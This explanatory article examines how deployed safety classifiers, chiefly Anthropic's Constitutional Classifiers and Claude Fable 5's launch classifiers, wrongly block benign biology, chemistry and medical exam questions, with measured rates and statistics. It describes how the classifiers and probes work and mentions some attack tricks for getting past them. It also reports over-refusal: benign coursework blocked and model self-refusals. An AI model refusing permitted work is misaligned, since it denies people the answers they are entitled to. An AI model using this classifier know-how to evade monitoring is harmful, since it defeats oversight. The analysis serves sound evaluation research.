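# False positives of deployed safety classifiers on scientific and security test questions

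## What a safety classifier does and what counts as a false positive

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the AI model it guards, that scores users' requests or the model's answers and can block either. AI companies use these classifiers mainly to keep their strongest models from helping with weapons and cyberattacks. The classifiers also block some harmless requests, including exam questions. One was a high-school biology question on natural selection, in which a change in the environment favours the tallest giraffes. When anonymous testers sent it to Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, they received an error message saying that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the testers' write-up, reports that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered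 this question and the other 119 in the set through the same software.

A student would find this annoying, but it is worse for someone measuring the model. A blocked multiple-choice question produces no letter to compare with the answer key, so a simple scoring script marks it wrong and the total drops, regardless of what Fable 5 knows about natural selection. In a note under the benchmark table in *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the successor model, Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards intervened on some tasks and probably lowered the scores. Testing without the classifiers would not solve the problem either, because the score would describe a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use, as DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out.

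### From request to answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the design that Anthropic's later systems build on. It has two classifiers, each a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned only for classification. The first reads the input. In Anthropic's apps, the checks cover files, stored memory, web search results and material from connected services as well as the user's question, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. An evaluator can reasonably expect the same if the harness (the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and instructions during a test) loads data files or lets the model search the web.

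If the input passes, the model starts streaming its answer. After each token (a word or part of one), the second classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out harmful, given the text so far. Once the estimate crosses a threshold, the stream stops, but this can't retract text already on the screen.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads the question and answer together, because a classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that the question would reveal. For instance, attackers had told the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. The paper also added a first-stage classifier that uses less computing time than the main one. It passes suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to the second classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the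 first stage therefore uses some extra computing time but does not by itself block an answer.

What happens after a block depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, the default is a fallback, in which a less capable Opus model answers under a label with its name. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses. The testers sent the giraffe question through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and got a hard error with no answer from another model. Anthropic lists Claude Code among the products where automatic switching works, and the testers don't explain why it did not happen in their runs. For requests sent through the API (the interface that software uses to call the model), Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes a formally successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "bio" or "cyber". The response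 contains no text if the block came before any output, and can contain a fragment if the block came midway.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found both kinds of refusal when they ran Fable 5 on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist medical exam questions. Of 305 refused items, 266 came back empty and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that broke off. They saw no sign of a fallback to Opus 4.8, and they contrasted this with Anthropic's statement at release that blocked queries fall back to that model. Fallback was probably not turned on. On the API it is off until the developer requests it, and Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn Anthropic's customers that they must request it in every call.

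Turning fallback on can lead a tester to attribute answers to the wrong model. If a streamed answer is blocked midway, the fallback model continues from the fragment, so two models write the finished text. Anthropic also routes later turns in that conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour. Someone running long tasks could record many Opus answers as Fable's unless she checks the usage record, which lists the model behind each turn.

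### Blocks and model refusals

A model can also decline on its own because it was trained to. This is called a model refusal, and loosening the classifier does not prevent it. Model refusals and classifier blocks are easy to confuse in the logs. Bricken and colleagues note that Anthropic's API returns the same stop reason for both, and that the category identifies the classifier behind a block. But the category can be empty when a refusal fits none of the named policy areas.

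In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) counted provider blocks and model refusals separately. They gave AI agents routine biology tasks adapted from published research, searched the logs for the message or code that marks each provider's blocks, and used another model to check the remaining runs for refusals. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model itself declined 4%. The second figure probably understates the model's own caution, since GPT-5.5 could not decline tasks that the filter had already stopped. For Claude, Wintermute and colleagues count every Anthropic response with the stop reason "refusal" as a block. If the description by Bricken and colleagues also holds for the older Claude models in that test, some of those blocks were model refusals.

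### Where to put the threshold

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it blocks. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Only a better classifier can block more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

Why would anyone choose a threshold that stops a great many harmless requests? Suppose a request has probability *p* of being harmful, that letting a harmful one through costs *H*, and that blocking a harmless one costs *c*. Blocking is the cheaper choice whenever *pH* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

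*p* > *c* / (*c* + *H*).

If a miss (*H*) is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block (*c*), the developer should block any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, even one that is 99.9% certain to be innocent. Nearly all blocks near that cutoff will be wrongful, but the policy is still right if the ratio is correct. The ratio is open to dispute because nobody has a good measurement of *H*, and *c* falls more on biologists and students than on the company that sets the threshold. Falling back to another model makes *c* smaller, because the user still gets some answer.

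Sharma and colleagues first set limits on wrongful blocks, for example at most 5% of single questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then looked for the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. This way, they didn't have to put a number on the harm a catastrophe would cause.

Anthropic had the opposite priorities for Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could significantly help a weapons developer, and that malicious requests are hard to distinguish from honest ones. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. Anthropic adds that a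 more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The argument is coherent, but it depends on capability tests that Anthropic ran on its own model. Wrongly blocking a test question also lowers an evaluation score by the same amount whether or not the block was deliberate.

### Three rates that people mix up

The *flag rate* is the share of all requests that a classifier blocks. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign requests that it blocks. *Precision* is the share of blocked requests that are harmful. The counts below are invented.

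| Invented example | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign biology questions | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Other benign requests | 18 | 9,582 | 9,600 |
| All requests | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Here the flag rate is 288 in 10,000, or 2.9%. The false-positive rate is 198 in 9,900, or 2%. Precision is 90 in 288, about 31%, so more than two in three blocks are wrongful even though 98% of benign requests get through. The false-positive rate in the biology row is 60%, but the overall figures don't show this because biology questions make up so little of the traffic.

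Published figures are often uninformative. When Fable 5 launched, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the classifiers left over 95% of sessions unaffected. That figure gives a flag rate per session, and it could be accurate even if the classifiers blocked every biology question. Sharma and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the share of user traffic their system refuses, which is fair only if nearly all of that traffic is harmless. Anthropic also switches between volumes and rates when describing Fable 5's false positives. Its developer documentation says customers pay for certain early blocks, including those on biology, because Anthropic measures "low volumes of false positives" in those categories, while its help page for app users says false-positive *rates* are lowest there. Neither page gives a denominator.

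If every question on an ordinary exam is benign, every flag is a false positive. The flag rate then equals the false-positive rate, and precision is zero however good the classifier is. The remaining difficulty is deciding which questions count as benign.

### Benign by what standard?

One way to define a false positive is as a block of something the developer's written policy treats as harmless. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a list of permitted and forbidden content that it calls a constitution. The example in Sharma and colleagues' paper treats high-school chemistry as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. Anthropic's accompanying blog post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives recipes for mustard as a harmless example and recipes for mustard gas as a harmful one. Under this definition, false positives include blocks in what Anthropic calls the safety margin,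 material that is very likely benign but that the classifier stops as a precaution. The giraffes therefore count as a false positive on Anthropic's own terms.

Under this standard, whoever writes the policy also sets the error rate. If they classify a whole field as dangerous, no block in that field counts as a false positive. *BioFirewall* (2026), for example, presents a screening layer for AI agents that write genomes. The screen wrongly flags 6.8% of clearly benign genes, but this figure excludes genes that it "would defensibly flag", which go into a separate group. Excluding them may be reasonable, and the criteria are explicit, but the 6.8% figure does not cover the hardest cases.

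A second standard is expert judgement of each item. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to biological research prompts, includes a prompt in its should-refuse set only if it is specific enough that a knowledgeable evaluator would independently agree that refusal is right. An item can likewise count as benign if a specialist sees no meaningful help towards harm in the answer. But specialists differ. Wintermute and colleagues, whose team included 14 subject-matter experts, hold that a biosecurity refusal test has no single correct answer, and *BioTIER* (2026), another biology refusal benchmark, acknowledges that the line between benign and dangerous information still needs a better definition.

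The third standard is whether the answer is already public. If it is in a textbook, blocking it doesn't keep it from anyone. Wintermute and colleagues use a version of this argument for their routine tasks, which all derive from published work. They argue that a system that refuses these tasks is stricter than the journals that published the methods. They don't call the tasks perfectly safe, and they are right not to, because public facts can do harm once someone has collected, checked and fitted them to a particular purpose, which a capable model does well. This objection applies much less to a question whose whole answer is one letter.

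Different standards for what counts as a false positive can disagree about the same virology question. The anonymous testers found that Fable 5's classifier blocked 11 of 15 virology questions. They quote none of them, but an invented example of the same type is "Which enzyme does a retrovirus use to copy its RNA into DNA?" A virologist would call this first-year material, and any textbook gives the answer (reverse transcriptase), so a block is a false positive by expert judgement and by public availability. Under the written policy, the block is correct, or at least defensible, because Anthropic lists virology among the dual-use subjects (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) that Fable 5 hands to a weaker model. This reading is a little less certain because Anthropic promises in the same announcement that people learning biology in an educational setting will see fewer fallbacks,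 and they could include a student asking a retrovirus question for homework.

The false positive rate depends on whether virology questions count as benign. The testers counted all 43 blocks on their 120 questions as false positives, a rate of 36%. Anthropic's policy would exclude virology from the benign set, which leaves 32 false positives on 105 questions, or 30%.

Some tests leave more room for this kind of dispute than others, and four benchmarks come up often in the documented cases. MMLU, the source of the giraffe question, has multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, from school to professional level. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and most published scores use a subset called Diamond. Humanity's Last Exam collects very hard questions from specialists in many fields. Terminal-Bench gives an AI agent practical tasks at the command line, so anyone judging what is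 benign has to look at a series of actions, some of which may resemble an attack.

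## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on user traffic and on chemistry exams

In 2025 Sharma and colleagues reported that their Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points. In an appendix, they reported that the classifiers blocked 26.05% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. The appendix figure is the relevant one for anyone about to run a science benchmark through a guarded model, and the way Anthropic built and tuned the classifiers partly explains it.

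### From written rules to thresholds

The version that Sharma and colleagues tried on exams covered only chemical weapons. Its list of harmful content includes acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists agents with almost no peaceful use. It also includes evading the controls on those chemicals and on the less restricted ones in Schedule 2. The harmless list has about forty chemistry entries, including the chemistry of baking, soap, fireworks and batteries, and high-school lab procedures. The topics this classifier should let through also include making a fake ID and hacking into hospitals, since they have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

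Anthropic then used a "helpful-only" model to write requests for each category, and harmful and harmless answers to them. It had trained this model to be useful without training it to refuse. Anthropic produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known attacks. It fine-tuned an input classifier and an output classifier on the results and on a pool of ordinary harmless queries, which a contractor had generated, according to Anthropic's blog post.

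Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers with and without the examples from the harmless list and found that including them improved resistance to attacks by over 40%. The harmless examples help because the developers hold false positives under a fixed limit. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry low scores produces fewer false positives, so the developers can lower its threshold and catch more attacks while staying within the limit.

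Very little on the harmless list resembles a graduate exam, however. The closest entries are the principles of chromatography and spectroscopy and the chemistry of nanomaterials. Anthropic also left out the "benign" examples that its automated attack generator had produced, because they were too similar to the harmful categories and added noise. Sharma and colleagues advise other developers to check that benign training queries are not close to the boundary between the two classes. This may well make training more stable, but it also leaves the classifier with few examples of harmless chemistry that looks alarming.

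The thresholds came last. Sharma and colleagues chose them within three limits on wrongful blocks:

- on WildChat conversations of several turns, an increase in false positives of at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model;
- on single WildChat questions, a false-positive rate of at most 5%;
- on OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring how often models refuse harmless prompts, an increase of at most 5 points.

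None of these limits covers exam questions. A pair of thresholds could block every graduate chemistry question and still meet all the limits, as long as few such questions appear in WildChat or OR-Bench.

### Three rates on Claude.ai traffic

The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic set its thresholds for strong resistance to attack, and the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which Sharma and colleagues concede was impractical. An improved version covered the same weapons with classifiers fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and refused about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point increase in refusals with the chemical-weapons version, which they ran on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from free and paying users.

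These figures fell partly because Anthropic improved the classifiers after the prototype, expanding the harmless rules, recalibrating the thresholds and varying the training examples more. But the drop from 1.74% to 0.38% also reflects a narrower task, detecting one kind of weapon instead of four. The 0.38% includes only refusals beyond those the model already made by itself, while Sharma and colleagues give the 44% and 1.74% as plain shares of traffic. For a 2025 product that also screened for biological weapons, 1.74% is the closer guide.

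An increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations is 19 more refusals. Anthropic reports in its blog post that the increase was not statistically significant, but the error bars treat the refusal rates with and without the classifiers as separate estimates. A classifier can only add blocks, so if Anthropic scored the same conversations and answers both ways, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals. The remaining uncertainty is how well 19 cases in 5,000 represent the rest of the traffic, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

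### Chemistry exams and chemistry chat

The classifiers blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, which are at school and college level, and 26.05% of those in GPQA. Sharma and colleagues count all these blocks as false positives. That seems right under their written policy, because an exam question is very unlikely to ask how to produce a Schedule 1 agent or evade export controls. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) uses college chemistry homework as its example of what Claude should help with. If a tester marks blocked questions wrong, a model that would otherwise answer every question correctly would score at most 74% on the GPQA chemistry questions.

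Sharma and colleagues don't publish any of the blocked questions, so the cause is partly guesswork. It may be the instruction that the input classifier receives with each conversation. This tells the classifier to flag anything that could be useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons, and also any dialogue so obscure that the reader has "no idea what it's talking about". Anthropic added the second part to stop people from hiding requests in code. A small model might also apply it to legitimate chemistry questions that are dense with reagents and structural names, though Sharma and colleagues don't test this.

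Results for everyday chemistry fall between those for the two exams. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet identify WildChat conversations about chemistry, kept those it was at least 99% confident about, and sampled 500 single questions and 500 longer conversations. The guarded model itself declined 3.6% of these 1,000 samples, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

| Material | Rate | What the rate counts |
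|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points | Refusals added to the model's own |
| MMLU chemistry | 1.50% | Blocks of benign exam questions |
| 1,000 WildChat chemistry queries | 3.4% | Blocks added to the model's own refusals |
| GPQA chemistry | 26.05% | Blocks of benign exam questions |

The 3.4% is about nine times the figure for general traffic. It could be too high as a false-positive rate, because the conversations were selected only for being about chemistry, without screening out harmful requests. The selection prompt listed buying chemicals and transporting dangerous ones as qualifying topics, so some of the roughly 34 blocks may have been correct. The figure could also be too low, because Anthropic had used WildChat to set the thresholds, and a classifier tends to look better on the kind of data used to tune it.

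The classifiers wrongly flagged MMLU's chemistry questions less often than user chats, perhaps because school chemistry is explicitly on the harmless list and exam questions rarely ask where to buy anything. Being an exam question is therefore not enough to set off these classifiers, but they flagged advanced chemistry at 17 times the rate for school and college chemistry.

False-positive rates in live use may be somewhat higher than any of these. Sharma and colleagues' automated tests mostly score complete answers, but a deployed classifier would stop an answer as soon as its score crossed the threshold. It could therefore stop a long worked solution halfway through, even if the complete solution would have looked harmless.

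### How 0.38% and 26% fit together

The overall block rate is an average of the rates for different kinds of request, weighted by how common each kind is. Let *s* be the share of traffic that resembles GPQA chemistry, *e* the block rate on that share, and *o* the block rate on everything else. Then

overall rate = *s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × *o*.

If 1% of conversations involved graduate-level chemistry, which is probably an overestimate for a general chat product, 100,000 conversations would include 1,000 such conversations. At a rate of 26.05%, the classifiers would block about 260 of these, adding 0.26 percentage points to the overall rate. If they also blocked 0.12% of the other 99,000, or about 119, the total would be roughly 380, which matches the published 0.38%. If only 0.1% of conversations involved graduate-level chemistry, they would add just 0.026 points, and a sample of 5,000 would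 contain about five of them, of which the classifiers would block one or two.

On a benchmark made up of graduate chemistry, *s* is 100% and the average is simply *e*. The tester gets the full 26%.

The same equation caps the exam rate *e* at the overall rate divided by *s*, which is a loose limit when *s* is small. If graduate chemistry makes up 1% of traffic, an overall rate of 0.38% implies that the classifiers block no more than 38% of it. If it makes up 0.1%, they could block all of it without contradicting the published figure. An evaluator who expects a chemistry benchmark to lose about 0.38% of its questions is assuming that the benchmark resembles Claude.ai traffic. The gap persisted after the 2025 system. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused medical exam questions at rates well above the average Anthropic reports, which is under 5% of sessions.

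### Whether a larger classifier would fix it

Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result mainly to a small model's inability to follow graduate chemistry well enough to recognise it as harmless. They therefore expect larger and better classifiers to make fewer of these mistakes. As evidence, they plot false-positive rates on GPQA and MMLU chemistry against classifier size, and report that the rates generally fall as size increases.

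The explanation is plausible and fits the jump between MMLU and GPQA, but the plot is weak support for a claim about deployed systems. To compare sizes fairly, Sharma and colleagues fixed robustness at 20%, which presumably means that they set each classifier's threshold to catch a fifth of the attacks. Their finished system stopped more than 95%. A classifier that only has to catch a fifth can use a very high threshold and block only the most blatant cases. To catch nearly all the attacks, it needs a lower threshold, where well-disguised attacks and difficult but legitimate chemistry questions may get similar scores. A larger classifier could separate the blatant cases better and still confuse the difficult ones. Sharma and colleagues don't report a comparison of classifier sizes at about 95% robustness, which would be the relevant test.

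The remedy is also expensive. Anthropic moved from Sonnet-based classifiers to Haiku-based ones to reduce computation, and even the smaller pair added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Later small models may be capable enough, as Sharma and colleagues expect. Running GPQA chemistry again with a newer classifier would test that forecast.

The classifier may also block advanced chemistry because it saw little harmless advanced chemistry in training, though the published evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If so, Anthropic could fix much of the problem by writing more rules. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that an earlier version blocked too often, adding those topics to the rules, and retraining. Cunningham and colleagues later suggested, as future work, generating examples to teach the classifier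 where the boundary between harmful and harmless lies. Revisions can have large effects. Anthropic reports that its August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and warned that they might occasionally affect legitimate queries. The classifiers screen API requests as well as chats, so benchmark questions sent through the API are screened too. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains this for that model.

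The redesigned system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 begins with a linear probe. This is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads and writes. At each token the probe estimates the probability of harm as

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ is a function that squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), had found that probes of this kind performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

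Parts of the probe's training are meant to reduce false positives. The probe's raw scores are averaged over 16 tokens, so one alarming chemical name has little effect unless the surrounding text is alarming too. The training penalty is also heaviest where the probe is most confident of harm. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is therefore penalized heavily, and appropriately, because in live use it would end the answer.

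When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to bypass the safeguards, whereas OpenAI's two-stage monitors begin with a filter for sensitive topics.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe had escalated.

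### What the 0.05% counts

Anthropic's post about the new system calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused. They report no labelling of the traffic and don't count how many flagged queries were harmless, so the figure is a flag rate rather than a false positive rate. A United Nations University blog post similarly presents the original classifiers' 0.38% as roughly 1 in 260 legitimate queries wrongly flagged.

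When nearly all traffic is harmless, an unlabelled flag rate roughly caps the false positive rate. If the system flags 0.05% of that traffic, it can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.05% of the harmless queries, and the true rate could be as low as zero. Anthropic's wording is fair as a worst case for general traffic, but the flag rate doesn't measure how often a flag is right.

The 87% drop is harder to defend because it compares an increase in refusals under chemical-weapons rules in 2025 with a flag rate on different traffic for a different model. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, and found that it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that rate to 0.050% is about a third. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one, 0.038% and 0.036%. These comparisons are also rough, since the systems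 guarded different models, but they suggest that most of the fall from 0.38% came before the redesign.

Anthropic had already claimed, in a Sonnet 4.5 launch post quoted by CyberScoop, that it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing them and twofold since Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025. The quoted passage gives no rates, but the reductions are consistent with the traffic figures, since a tenth of 0.38% is 0.038% and half of 0.073% is about 0.037%. If the claim is based on those figures, the "false positives" were again blocks of unlabelled traffic.

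The overall flag rate of 0.05% is again a weighted average, so the classifiers could still flag 26% of graduate chemistry questions if such questions make up less than about one in 520 queries. The exam rate has probably fallen, because the newer thresholds are stricter about false positives. In their main comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues allow each system to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat, whereas the 2025 limit on single questions was 5%. The size of any drop is unknown, because they used GPQA Diamond only to measure how much certain attacks reduce a model's accuracy and don't report how many of its questions the classifiers block when asked normally.

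The paper's only remark about science is that the probe flagged benign scientific requests at a higher rate than the separate classifiers did. It gives no number and doesn't describe the requests. The researchers had set each of these classifiers, including the probe, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so the difference appeared despite equal refusal rates on general chat. The probe now carries slightly more than half the weight in the final score.

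## Claude Fable 5 on textbook biology, chemistry and medicine questions

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked most biology and chemistry requests, whereas its 2025 classifiers had blocked advanced chemistry questions by mistake. Anthropic announced at launch that the model would hand these requests to Claude Opus 4.8 for the time being, and that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers every kind of use, while a biology exam consists entirely of material that Anthropic had decided to block.

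### Why Anthropic blocked a whole subject

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it no longer trusted that approach because it worried that well-resourced groups would use its models for very risky biological research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

Anthropic's main example was a test of Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. The model had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to deliver genes. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had not published the variants it developed for the test, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The model outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. Anthropic argues that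 the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

That is a good reason to screen requests about designing viral shells but a weak one for blocking school biology, which Anthropic doesn't claim is dangerous. Anthropic says it blocked the wider range because it could not separate harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely in time for the release. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which is mostly about the cybersecurity classifiers, also argues that many tricks for getting around a classifier take an attacker only slightly past its boundary. If the classifier has a wide safety margin, that attacker reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

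The argument justifies some margin but doesn't establish how wide it should be. Two months later Anthropic narrowed the biology margin considerably and reported that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Either the launch margin was wider than necessary, or Anthropic needed those weeks of work to narrow it safely. Anthropic holds the second view, and outsiders have little evidence to check it.

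The public had access to the launch version for only about five and a half weeks. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on it, and restored access on 1 July. The new biology classifier took effect on 6 August.

### The 120-question probe

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the anonymous write-up that includes the giraffe question, is the most direct test of the launch classifier on textbook questions. The testers took the first 15 test questions from each of eight MMLU subjects. They used school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics to check for blocks with no conceivable reason. School biology, college chemistry and college medicine were ordinary coursework close to what the classifier targets. The testers expected blocks in virology and computer security.

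The testers sent each question once, in a separate Claude Code process, and told the model to reply with only the letter. A script recorded either an answer or the usage-policy error, so nobody had to judge whether a reply counted as a refusal. Opus 4.8 answered every question under the same procedure. The last column below is calculated from the testers' counts.

| MMLU subject | Blocked | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
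|---|---|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% |
| School mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% |

The classifier blocked a chemistry question about how many phases can be at equilibrium in a mixture of three components, a standard exercise on the Gibbs phase rule. It also blocked a medicine question about how long the body takes to rebuild phosphocreatine, a short-term energy store in muscle, after very intense exercise. In biology, it blocked a question about which change to a strand of messenger RNA would do the most damage.

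The visible answer to each of these questions would have been a single letter, so the subject of the question almost certainly triggered the classifier.

The testers' overall block rate of 36% is a poor measure of the classifier because it depends on which subjects they chose. If they had left out mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, the same 43 blocks would have given a rate of 57%. The rate for the three coursework subjects is more informative. The classifier blocked 32 of those 45 questions, or 71%, with a Wilson interval of 57% to 82%. A block rate at even the low end of that interval would ruin a benchmark score.

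### What 15 questions per subject can establish

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed result reasonably well. The simplest method takes the observed rate and adds a margin on each side, calculated from that same rate. It fails here, because at 15 out of 15 the calculated margin is zero, as if 15 questions had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the margin from each candidate for the true rate. If *p* is the candidate, *p̂* the observed rate and *n* the number of questions, the 95% interval contains every *p* that satisfies

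|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For school biology, *p̂* is 1 and *n* is 15, and the condition reduces to *p* ≥ 15/(15 + 1.96²), which is 80%, so the classifier could have let through as many as one school biology question in five. For a subject with no blocks, the same algebra gives an upper limit of 1.96²/(15 + 1.96²), or 20%.

The second limitation weakens two of the testers' claims. They conclude that the cybersecurity classifier never fires on knowledge questions, but 15 questions are too few to rule out a block rate of 20%. They also describe mathematics, philosophy and econometrics as clean. Those three subjects together had no blocks in 45 questions, which lowers the upper limit on the block rate to about 8%. A serious problem in those subjects is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

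The testers claim that the classifier blocked introductory biology more often than virology, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The classifier blocked all 15 biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions (73%). If the subject made no difference, there would be a 5% chance that all four unblocked questions were in virology (1,365 of the 27,405 ways to choose four questions from 30). The opposite result, with all four in biology, would have been equally unlikely, so the two-sided *p*-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.10.

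The gaps between school biology and the other two coursework subjects are better supported. The same test gives about 0.02 for biology against chemistry and 0.006 for biology against medicine. These gaps fit Anthropic's later statement that it had launched with "almost all biology queries blocked", and they suggest that the classifier did not block chemistry and medicine as broadly.

The results support a more modest version of the testers' claim. They wanted to know whether the classifier could tell ordinary coursework from the material it was meant to catch, and it blocked 71% of the coursework and 73% of the other material. But MMLU's virology questions are also exam questions, so the comparison doesn't show how the classifier would treat a virologist's research requests.

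All these calculations assume that the 15 questions are a random sample of their subject, but the testers took the first 15. The real uncertainty is larger if neighbouring questions resemble each other. The testers also sent each question only once, so the test can't show whether the classifier would give the same result twice. They would have needed about 90 questions to estimate the chemistry rate to within ten percentage points either way.

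### Did Claude Code cause some of the blocks?

The write-up has no named author or date. It lists the files and scripts needed to repeat the test, and it warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model.

The testers list Claude Code version 2.1.161, but *Fable 5 in Claude Code*, a third-party guide from mcp.directory, gives 2.1.170 as the minimum version for Fable 5. The older version may have accepted the model when the testers requested it by name, or they may have recorded the wrong number. An old version might also explain why they got hard errors where Claude Code normally switches to Opus.

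If Claude Code switched models on some questions, the testers undercounted the blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the program records a switch in a separate log event, not in the answer text. A script that read only the answer text would have attributed Opus's answer to Fable 5.

Claude Code could also have raised the count, because it sends the model its own instructions, and sometimes files, along with the question. In an extreme case described in The Register's report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, found that Fable 5's input classifier switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every Claude Code session, even when he typed "Hello". The classifier was presumably reacting to something else in the context, such as material about his work on disease.

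In the probe, 60 questions outside biology, chemistry and medicine went through, so whatever Claude Code added did not cause blocks by itself. It could still have pushed borderline questions over the blocking threshold. Sending similar questions without Claude Code would test this.

### Medical exams sent directly to the model

Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 on eight biomedical benchmarks in July 2026. They sent each question through the API as a single message, with no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), so Claude Code can't be the main explanation for the blocks. Fable 5 refused between 8% and 99.4% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The count may include a few refusals by the model itself, since they counted any refusal message as well as Anthropic's stop reason.

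Fable 5 refused 222 (17.4%) of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a set written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Of the refused questions, 92.3% were from Step 1, which tests basic science, whereas the later steps test clinical judgement. The published shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 205 of 679 Step 1 questions (30%, with a Wilson interval of 27% to 34%) and 17 of the other 594 (3%).

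Basic science questions, such as how a receptor works, were roughly ten times as likely to be refused as questions about what to do for a patient. MedXpertQA's image questions show the same pattern, with basic science making up 62.5% of the refusals but only 13.6% of the baseline. Many of the refused questions described a patient but asked about anatomy or mechanism, so a clinical setting did not reliably prevent refusal.

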